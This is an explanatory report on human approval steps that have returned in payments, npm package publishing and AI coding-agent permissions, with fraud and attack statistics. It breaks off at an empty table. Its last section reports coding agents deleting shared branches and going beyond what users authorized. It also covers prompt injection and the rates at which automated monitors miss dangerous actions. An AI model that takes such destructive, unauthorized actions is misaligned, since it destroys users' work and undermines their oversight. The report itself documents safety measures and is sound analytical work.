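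If the builder is a thief, he will probably move the money on quickly, often through "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

The old system's delay gave the woman three days to discover that the builder didn't exist, and she lost that time with instant payments. Neither system gave her a second approver.

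### Fraud that the customer authorizes

Most of a bank's checks test whether the person using an account is its owner. These checks work fairly well against thieves with stolen passwords or card numbers. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the industry stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way in 2025.

In authorized push-payment fraud, a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. A push payment is sent by the payer's bank, unlike a card payment, which the shop's bank collects. The password, phone and one-time code are genuine, so the payment passes the bank's security checks. UK losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses to unauthorized fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million.

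UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay someone real but pays a criminal instead. For example, a home buyer might get an email that seems to come from her lawyer, with new account details for the deposit. In a malicious-payee scam, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but the investment, romance or goods are fake. Malicious-payee scams cost £437 million in 2025, up 35%. Redirection scams fell from more than half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter.

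Business email compromise is usually a redirection scam aimed at companies. A criminal breaks into or imitates the email account of a supplier or a senior manager, then asks an employee to pay a new account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 and puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint. Maker-checker, which requires a second employee to approve the payment, may not help because both employees can believe the same email.

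### What each kind of friction can stop

| Friction | Who must act | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | The payer, when the bank reports a mismatch | Redirection to an account in another name | Malicious payees, whose names match |
| Warning | The payer | Scams the payer already half suspects | Scams by someone the payer trusts |
| Holding period | The payer, the bank or the police, during the wait | Any scam that someone recognizes in time | Scams that take months to recognize |
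| Limit on new payees | The bank | Large first payments, including by a thief with a stolen password | Scams that start small |
| Call to a known number | The company's employee | Impersonation of a supplier or manager | Dishonest suppliers |

Suppose a criminal posing as the supplier emails new account details to the manufacturer that owes it $4,800. If the new account is in another name, a name check will report a mismatch, but the criminal can explain in the email that the supplier now uses its parent company's account. A phone call to the supplier is safer, as long as the clerk takes the number from an old contract and not from the email. She only has to call when account details change, so the company can keep this check even if a program pays every ordinary invoice.

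Investment and romance scams are harder to stop. UK Finance says victims who trust the payee are likely to ignore warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average, so a limit on the first payment would do little to stop most later payments.

Sometimes only another person can persuade the victim not to pay. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often have to speak to customers directly, which the banks call "breaking the spell". Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff can call the police. In April 2025, one employee called them for two customers whose roofers wanted another £15,000 for guttering and were waiting outside in their van. The scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, or about £4,900 per emergency call. But victims now make only about 1% of their scam payments in a branch,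 so most never meet an employee who could intervene.

### Name checks, refunds and delays in the UK

The UK added name checks first. The largest banking groups introduced them from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions, and more firms added them in 2023 and 2024.

Refunds were voluntary at first. In 2023, firms that had signed an industry code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%. The second figure excludes TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee.

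Since October 2024, refunds have been mandatory. If the Leeds customer reports the scam, her bank normally has to refund her within five business days, and the thief's bank bears half the cost. Her bank can deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to pay more than £85,000 per claim. It can also refuse if she was careless, unless she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder for her to protect herself.

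The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a larger British manufacturer would get nothing back. They also exclude international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. By March 2026 customers had made about 438,300 claims, nearly a third of which were outside the rules, according to PSR (2026). Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money the rules covered.

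A 2024 UK law also lets a bank hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). The bank must tell the customer why, and can use the time to contact the other bank or the police. Frontier Economics left both this law and name checks out of its evaluation, so the results below can't show how much either helped.

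### Whether refunds led banks to add checks

The refund rules gave banks a financial reason to prevent scams. The change was greatest for the bank receiving the money, which had rarely paid anything before and now owed half of each refund.

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 firms and found that scam losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%.

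One would expect this pattern if the rules worked, but it isn't strong evidence that they did. Unusually high fraud rates at individual firms tend to fall back toward the average anyway, and the rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group.

The interviews are more convincing. A firm outside the voluntary code called the rules "the main driver behind the investment" it made after a review led by its chief executive. It began delaying riskier payments, monitored incoming money more closely, and improved its warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already gave refunds more often said the rules had sped up existing plans.

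UK Finance's figures, which show losses rising in 2025, seem to contradict the evaluation. The PSR explains that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim pays. UK Finance also includes business and international payments. UK Finance objects that Frontier's method under-reports romance and investment scams because victims can take months or years to notice them.

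Both have a point. Frontier's estimate of losses includes only scams that victims reported within six months. But the growth in investment scams doesn't explain the whole difference. Excluding those scams, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025, with no lasting fall. The 21% figure is good evidence about domestic scams that victims notice fairly soon, but little evidence about others.

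Frontier found little sign that refunds made customers careless or encouraged false claims. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy. Banks rejected just 0.5% of claims by value as false, though some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove.

### Where the fraud went

Some fraud probably moved to payments outside the refund rules. Frontier estimates that personal customers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since well before the rules began.

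The consumer group Which? (2026) also points out that the rules don't cover scam payments between two accounts at the same bank. UK Finance recorded 17,959 such payments in 2025, up from 4,868 the year before. The total was small, at £9.2 million.

This movement affects whether the policy was worth its cost. Firms spent an estimated £44–56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting, so a £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Frontier then adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international losses, which gives a range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the policy probably had a net benefit, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much fraud would have grown.

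### Small firms and risky customers

The industry's total refunds barely changed, because firms refunded 65% of a smaller sum instead of 54% of a larger one. But some firms paid more and others less. One firm's refunds rose by 2.6% of its revenue, which would be 6.5% of profit at a bank whose other costs take up 60% of revenue.

Small and growing firms say this makes it harder to enter the market and compete with large banks. Firms could also protect themselves by refusing customers who seem likely to send or receive scam payments, including some honest people who need an account. These are mostly predictions so far. The PSR sees no evidence that firms have left the market, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026), but one year is too short to tell whether fewer will enter.

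Refunds also still depend on where victims bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% of all losses, partly because firms record scams differently. The PSR planned to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

### 166 genuine payments for each fraud

Frontier's estimate of net benefit leaves out the time that honest customers lose when a bank holds their payments. This cost can be large because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent. (By value, the UK rate is close to this, at £116 per £1 million.) The bank's program holds 1% of payments and catches 60% of the fraud. It therefore holds 10,000 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent and 9,940 are genuine:

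9,940 / 60 ≈ 166

If every hold on a fraudulent payment succeeds, the bank delays about 166 genuine payments for each fraud it stops. If half the victims insist on paying anyway, the bank stops only 30 frauds, and the figure doubles to 331.

A more selective program would delay fewer genuine payments. If it held only 0.1% of payments and still caught 40% of the fraud, the bank would delay 24 genuine payments for each fraud it caught, but it would let 20 more frauds through.

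The bank also has to decide which customers to call. The average scam payment over Faster Payments was about £950 in 2025. If 0.6% of held payments are fraudulent, a call about a payment of that size protects about £5.70 on average. The sending bank would have paid only half of that, which is too little to pay for a ten-minute call. At the same fraud rate, a call about a £20,000 payment protects £120. It therefore makes sense for the bank to have staff call about large payments and to use automatic waits or warnings for the rest.

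Refund rules could lead banks to hold too many payments, because a bank pays when it misses a fraud but the customer bears most of the harm when a false alarm delays a payment, such as one for a house. Frontier found more friction in some payments, mainly the riskier ones, but no clear evidence that people were using Faster Payments less.

### Ten seconds in Europe

The EU tried to add a check without slowing payments. Its Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, gives banks ten seconds to deliver an instant payment in euros, at any hour. That leaves no time for a person to review a suspicious payment after the customer authorizes it.

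Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check, free of charge, whether the payee's name matches the account. They do this before the customer authorizes the payment. The ten-second limit starts only when the bank has received the payment order, so the time a customer spends considering a mismatch doesn't count toward it.

She can also ignore the mismatch and pay. A company that submits many payments as a batch can opt out of the check. If the manufacturer's program pays invoices in batches, the company could lose this protection against business email compromise unless it verifies new account details some other way.

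### Delays in Singapore and India

According to RBI's summary, banks in Singapore must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details, or starts a first transfer to a new payee. During that time the bank may block or limit outgoing payments. This also protects against a thief who has just taken over an account, because the delay gives the real owner a chance to notice.

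In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a much broader delay. It would hold most transfers above ₹10,000 (a little over $100) for an hour, during which the payer could cancel. Payments above that amount made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Payments to merchants would be exempt, and customers could exempt payees they trust, though RBI acknowledged that scammers might persuade victims to use that second exemption. Banks largely supported the delay but wanted a threshold of ₹25,000, according to Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026).

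EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, RBI also finalized rules for temporary holds on money or accounts linked to suspected fraud. These holds stop suspected mules from transferring the money elsewhere. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports that the September draft would have given account holders 20 days to explain a transaction.

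A separate draft would require banks, also from July 2027, to offer a "stop switch", limits that customers set themselves, and a check by a trusted person. MK's *RBI draft*, an article in The Pioneer, lists these measures in its summary but omits the general one-hour delay, so it is unclear whether RBI still plans to impose the delay.

The trusted-person check would be a true approval step. In the April version, customers aged 70 or over and customers with disabilities would need approval from a person of their choice for transfers above ₹50,000, unless they opted out. RBI reasons that a scammer is unlikely to be pressuring both people. But the trusted person would gain power over the customer's money, and an urgent payment would have to wait if that person didn't answer the phone.

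### Which safeguards came back

As with the software outages, "restored for fewer cases" here includes approvals that are new.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Name checks in the UK and euro area | In force | Replaced by an automated check |
| UK refunds | In force | Liability reassigned |
| UK power to delay suspicious payments | In force | Replaced by a holding period |
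| Singapore's 12-hour cooling-off period | In force | Replaced by a holding period |
| India's holds on suspected mule money | Final, from July 2027 | Replaced by a holding period |
| India's one-hour delay | Proposed in April, now unclear | Replaced by a holding period, if adopted |
| India's trusted-person check | Draft | Restored for fewer cases, if adopted |

Holding periods have returned more often than human approvers, which suggests that a shortage of reviewers is a bigger obstacle than the need for speed. But the holds in force apply only to suspicious payments or payments made after risky actions, so most payments are still instant. India's one-hour delay would have come closest to restoring a general wait, but it exempted merchants and trusted payees.

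Once the UK's refund rules made banks pay for the losses, some banks started or expanded payment holds and calls to customers, even though the rules didn't require either. A regulator can therefore bring back some delays and human checks without deciding which payments need them.

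## Automatic dependency updates and package publishing

Software developers have also begun adding delays back to package updates, which automation had made almost instant. Packages are pieces of code that other people have published for anyone to use, and most programs contain them. Developers have automated both publishing and installing new versions. In 2025 and 2026, attackers exploited the speed of these updates to get malicious code into hundreds of projects within hours.

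### How an update travels without a person

Suppose an online shop's checkout page uses axios, a package that lets a program exchange data with a server. The shop's developers get it from npm, GitHub's public registry of JavaScript packages. They can request one exact version or a range, such as every later release that should be compatible with 1.0.0. A range brings in bug fixes automatically, but it means trusting code that hasn't been written yet. Axios also relies on other packages, which rely on still others. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts the number of packages a modern JavaScript program relies on in the hundreds or thousands, most of which its developers never see.

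To keep up, the shop uses a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot. When a new version of axios appears, the bot opens a pull request that changes the version number in the shop's code, and the shop's automated tests run. If the team has turned on automatic merging, the change is merged once the tests pass. With continuous deployment, customers could have the new version minutes later. Passing tests show that the checkout page still works, but they don't rule out that the new code also copies passwords.

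Publishing can be just as automatic. A package's maintainer can log in and publish each version herself, or she can store a publishing token, a long secret string, in the system that builds the package and let that system publish new versions when she isn't there. Anyone who copies the token can also publish new versions of the package.

Automation has therefore removed both the maintainer's decision to publish a particular version and the user's decision to install it, so someone who steals one token can reach the shop's customers without anyone approving the release or its installation.

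*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that about 14% had used GitHub's own automatic merging for at least one Dependabot update. Other projects may merge automatically with different tools. Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one package version within a day of its release.

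### Three attacks on npm

On September 14, 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) in npm packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* explains that attackers took over maintainers' accounts and added a script that ran whenever someone installed an infected package. The script searched the victim's computer for passwords and tokens. If it found an npm token, it could infect that person's packages too. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained signs of the worm. GitHub doesn't say how long the first infected release had been available. A stolen token was enough to publish an infected package because no maintainer had to confirm the release.

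*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes a postmortem by the lead maintainer of axios that gives a more exact timeline of the March 31, 2026 attack. Attackers posing as a company invited the maintainer to an online meeting and tricked him into installing software that gave them control of his computer. They published a malicious version at 00:21 UTC and another around 01:00. Outsiders noticed at about the same time, but the attackers used his account to delete users' warnings. Another axios contributor then contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

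Axios normally published its current versions through an automated build, according to Trend Micro. But npm still accepted a long-lived token that allowed publishing without that build, VentureBeat reported.

Automatic updates then helped distribute the malicious code. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that the first public project updated to the malicious version through Dependabot after five minutes. At least 895 public repositories installed a malicious version. In the 527 that GitGuardian could still examine, bots had opened 154 pull requests for the update. Of the 95 that were merged, bots merged 50 and people apparently merged the other 45.

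The third attack hit TanStack, a family of packages for building websites, on May 11, 2026. Its maintainers had replaced stored tokens with short-lived credentials, and all of them used two-factor authentication, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. But the attacker exploited weaknesses in how the build system handled code from outsiders and took a credential from the running build. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to feedbagel's summary of the maintainers' postmortem. No person had to confirm any of these releases. Publishing them took about six minutes, according to *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026), and the maintainers and npm withdrew them within hours. devtake reports that the maintainers acknowledged in their postmortem that TanStack had no internal alerts and that they heard about the attack from a third party.

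### What each publishing control proves

After Shai-Hulud, GitHub said it would allow only three ways to publish on npm: by hand with two-factor authentication, with tokens that expire within seven days, or through trusted publishing.

Under trusted publishing, the build system proves to npm which project and which automated job is running, and receives a credential for that job only, so there is no stored token to steal. This also makes some thefts easier to spot. According to GitHub, if a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, security researchers investigate whether someone has stolen a maintainer's credentials.

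Trusted publishing proves where a release came from, but not that the code is harmless or that a maintainer wanted to release it. An attacker who controls the build can publish malicious code with genuine proof of origin, as happened at TanStack and again in August 2026 with a worm called ChainDrop. The Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) traces the ChainDrop attack to the release process of a package called keyv. The attackers used trusted publishing to release a malicious version of keyv, and the worm then published 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Together, these packages had over two billion installs a month (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

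The seven-day limit on tokens helps mainly against attackers who hoard stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months after the first, which GitHub had warned could happen. It does little against a worm that uses each token immediately.

Two-factor confirmation shows that someone with access to the maintainer's second factor, such as a security key, took part, but not that the maintainer read the code. It protects an automated release only if the process pauses for the maintainer's confirmation.

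With staged publishing, the build system uploads a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced its general availability on May 22, 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. Maintainers can also restrict trusted publishing so that the build system can only add packages to the queue.

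This is a true approval step, and it can work even if the maintainer doesn't understand every line. If 84 releases appear in the queue when she hasn't planned any, she has good reason to reject them. A worm would also need human approval to spread to each new package. But an attacker who controls the build could add malicious code to a release she expects. To catch that, she would have to examine the finished package as well as the source code. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that the two can differ, creating blind spots for reviewers.

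Staged publishing lets the person who wrote the code approve its release, so it isn't maker-checker. Approval can also become a formality. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve up to 100 package versions with a single two-factor check, as long as each belongs to a different package. If the TanStack attacker had staged two versions of each of the 42 packages, a careless maintainer could have released all 84 versions with two checks.

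Staged publishing is also optional. It had been available for about ten weeks when ChainDrop struck, but maintainers had to opt in and change their build systems.

### How quickly people find malicious releases

A user can reduce the risk without relying on the publisher by waiting before installing a new version, a practice developers call a cooldown. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarizes William Woodruff's argument that people usually spot a malicious release of a popular package within hours, before a project that waits a few days would install it.

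Several recent attacks fit that argument, and one clearly doesn't:

| Attack | Time before removal |
|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| axios, March 2026 | Just under 3 hours |
| durabletask (a Microsoft package on PyPI, the Python registry), May 2026 | About 2 hours |
| MALFEX, eight npm packages | Campaign active for about three years |

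The chalk and debug figure comes from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, and Schneider gives the figures for Nx and durabletask. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes MALFEX, whose operators published their first malicious package in August 2023.

The best available estimate is that a seven-day wait would have avoided 80% of attacks. It comes from a review of ten attacks, cited in *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), in which eight lasted less than a week. With only ten attacks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, even if they were a random sample. The review also covers only attacks that were found and written about, so it excludes malicious releases that are still undiscovered. GitHub cites a larger review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, and concludes only that waiting could have filtered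 out the majority.

On the other hand, waiting before installing an update may prevent a larger share of the harm than of the attacks, because attacks on very popular packages do the most damage per hour and also attract the most scrutiny. MALFEX took about three years to reach 40,000 downloads. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 600,000 an hour, although many of these are of older versions.

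Most of the benefit of waiting to install a new release seems to come from the first day. Datadog calculated that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both the axios and Nx attacks, but it still recommends a week. An attacker who knows about the wait can write code that does nothing suspicious until the wait ends.

A waiting period also doesn't help when an attacker changes the code that an existing version label points to. Schneider reports that in June 2026, someone redirected 23 version labels of a widely used GitHub build tool to malicious code. Nothing new appeared in a registry, so no waiting period applied. Projects could have protected themselves by using a cryptographic fingerprint to specify the exact code they wanted. But that protection fails if a bot updates the fingerprint automatically, which GitGuardian found had happened in an earlier attack.

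### When the new version is a security fix

A waiting period also delays fixes. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited at least three days before proposing routine updates, but it proposes security updates immediately. This exception depends on a public notice that identifies a vulnerability and the version that fixes it, so an attacker shouldn't be able to skip the wait by calling a release urgent. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, that fix also has to wait. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) warns that the exception works only for projects that have switched on security updates. In Renovate, a rival bot, poorly written rules can delay security fixes along with other updates, according to Schneider.

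Delaying updates by a week adds little to the time an unannounced flaw lasts. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) estimates a median of 71 months between the release of the first vulnerable version and a public notice, and another week adds about 0.3%. But the danger rises sharply once a flaw is public and attackers know where to look, so exempting fixes for announced flaws from the delay matters much more than the delay's usual length.

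Out-of-date packages are already common in code written by AI. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave coding agents 60 tasks that called for outside packages. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an out-of-date version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. The paper's program, also called YUL, blocks these choices and directs the agent to the latest release, and it corrected more than 90% of them. But during the three hours of the axios attack, a rule like this could have directed agents to the malicious version. A safer rule would require the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for security fixes.

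Homebrew, a program for installing software, ignores npm and PyPI releases less than a day old, and a person reviews each version change before users receive it. Its maintainers decided against adding another delay on users' computers because it would postpone urgent fixes a second time. Schneider thinks the human review allows Homebrew to wait only one day, and recommends seven days for projects without it.

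Developers who adopt delays seem to keep them. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had set a delay in Dependabot, most often of seven days. Three had removed it temporarily while fixing technical problems, but none had given it up entirely by then. Projects that changed their general delay lengthened it. The evidence covers only ten months and comes from early adopters, who may be unusually committed.

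### If everyone waits

Critics argue that waiting to install new releases protects a project only because others install them right away. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, calls these early users "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". They get hacked, someone notices, and the projects that waited are safe. If everyone waited a week, the damage might start a week later.

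The usual reply is that scanners can examine a release without installing it in a real project. GitHub scans every version published on npm, where more than 30,000 packages appear each day. Good evidence shows that scanners can find malicious code on their own. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 malicious packages among 8,249 new ones on PyPI in three months, and PyPI's staff confirmed and removed all of them. Few of those packages would have been popular, though, so the result is weaker evidence that scanners would catch a malicious update to a package like axios.

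A commenter on Hacker News objected that if scanners were so good, the registry could run them before making a release available. Computing time shouldn't prevent this. The PyPI scanner took about 34 seconds per package, and at that rate about 12 machines could keep up with npm's 30,000 daily releases. False alarms are the bigger problem. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of releases, npm would block about 300 legitimate ones a day. GitHub therefore has a person confirm each detection before removing a package, although publishing one usually requires no human approval. A waiting period gives that person time to decide while fewer people are exposed.

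Both sides are probably partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scanners find 60% of malicious releases within a week and reports from people who installed them reveal another 20%. A project that waits a week while others install immediately avoids 80% of the attacks. If everyone waits, it avoids only 60%, because the users' reports come after the wait ends. The published accounts don't let us estimate the real shares. In the axios attack, outside detections and users' reports came at about the same time.

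Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes phased releases as a different answer to the fairness problem. Some users would still get each release before others, as in the staged rollouts that CrowdStrike adopted. But a registry could choose the early group at random, so the risk wouldn't always fall on people who never changed a setting.

### Where approval came back

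GitHub has added two other safeguards. It reports that since June 2026, npm has frozen the most important accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to respond. The axios attackers changed the account's email address, but future attackers can avoid doing so. Version 12 of npm's installation program stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them. Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop both relied on such scripts.

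| Remedy | What it establishes | What an attacker who controls the build can still do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | The release came from a particular build | Publish malicious code with genuine proof of origin | Replaced by an automated check |
| Seven-day tokens | Someone issued the token recently | Use a stored token immediately | Replaced by an automated check |
| Two-factor confirmation when publishing by hand | Someone had the maintainer's second factor | Publish through the build instead | Restored for fewer cases |
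| Staged publishing | A maintainer allowed this version | Add code to a release she expects | Restored for fewer cases |
| 72-hour account freeze | The owner had time to object | Publish without changing the account | Replaced by a holding period |
| Approval of installation scripts | The user allowed this script | Add code that runs later, when the program does | Restored for fewer cases |
| Minimum package age | The version has been public for a set time | Write code that stays hidden during the wait | Replaced by a holding period |

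Some package releases again require a human decision, mainly those from maintainers who choose staged publishing. For projects that use these packages, the main change is a three-day wait, after which they can still merge Dependabot's updates automatically without anyone reviewing them.

A lack of time to approve updates only partly explains this. Over ten months, Dependabot opened 95,516 ordinary version updates in the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied, or about 65 per project. At 15 minutes each, approving them would take each project about 1.6 hours a month. The harder problem is that 15 minutes is enough to read the release notes but not the code of axios and every package it relies on. The people who merged the malicious axios update presumably had the chance to look at it first, but a one-day wait would have protected them better than their own approval did.

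## Approval prompts for AI agents and the automated reviewers that replace them

A developer working with an AI coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of small approval decisions a day, because the agent can stop and ask before each action. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each introduced an AI model that reviews these requests in the developer's place, and Anthropic then made its reviewer the default.

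### How an agent asks permission

Suppose the developer asks an agent to correct the rounding error on the checkout page. An AI model chooses the first action, such as opening the file that calculates tax. A program on her computer carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action, such as editing a line, running the tests or downloading a missing package. Before an action that could do damage, the program can show her a permission prompt, which is a request to allow that one action, and wait for her answer.

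An approval prompt helps protect the user from the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples of such mistakes from an internal log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The approval prompt also gives the user a chance to notice prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

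She has three other options. She can confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can, for example, edit one folder but not use the internet. This is safe, but she has to adjust the sandbox whenever a task needs more access. She can turn off the prompts, which takes no effort but gives no protection. Or she can let an automated reviewer, usually another AI model, allow or block actions for her.

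### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code used to require approval for every file edit and command unless the user changed its settings. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated reviewer as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14.

By November 12, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run without a user present, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and a configuration for US health data still started in manual mode. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

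By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had already written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Switching to auto mode adds a check for users who had turned off every prompt, but it removes an approval step for those who read each prompt carefully.

OpenAI still advises Codex users to start with human approval for most tasks, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default works in a sandbox without internet access and can usually change only the current project. It edits files and runs routine commands there without asking, and requests approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI added an automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026, but users of the desktop app have to enable it in the settings before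 they can select it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, but the sandbox had already made most prompts unnecessary.

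### How the reviewer decides

Most actions in Claude Code never reach the reviewer. The agent can read and search files, run specific commands the user has allowed in advance, and edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits. The reviewer checks everything else, including most commands, internet requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends any user rule so broad that it would let almost any program run.

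The review has two stages. First, an AI model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it doesn't, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. This keeps the computation for most reviews low and removes most false alarms.

The reviewer model checks the agent's action against more than 20 rules, which prohibit things like mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company. It also considers whether the user authorized the action. If a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the reviewer should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

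The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer, and the contents of files and web pages because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer caught less overreach when Anthropic included this material. But without the results of earlier actions, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

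When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Codex differs on some of these points. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. Codex stops the agent after three rejections in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a rejected action, but the reviewer treats that approval only as evidence and can reject the action again.

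### Error rates in March

Anthropic tested its reviewer on three sets of actions before the launch:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

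The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this because an agent that stopped for every false alarm would bring back the interruptions.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

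The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute this result to using a different kind of workload from Anthropic's.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and 99.3% of certain prompt-injection attacks. The two companies used different test cases, so these results don't show whose reviewer is better.

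### A dangerous command among routine ones

None of these figures shows whether an automated reviewer does better than the person it replaces. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm.

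The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may reflect differences between testers, since someone who clicks quickly reaches 50 prompts sooner.

Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other results follow by subtraction:

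| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
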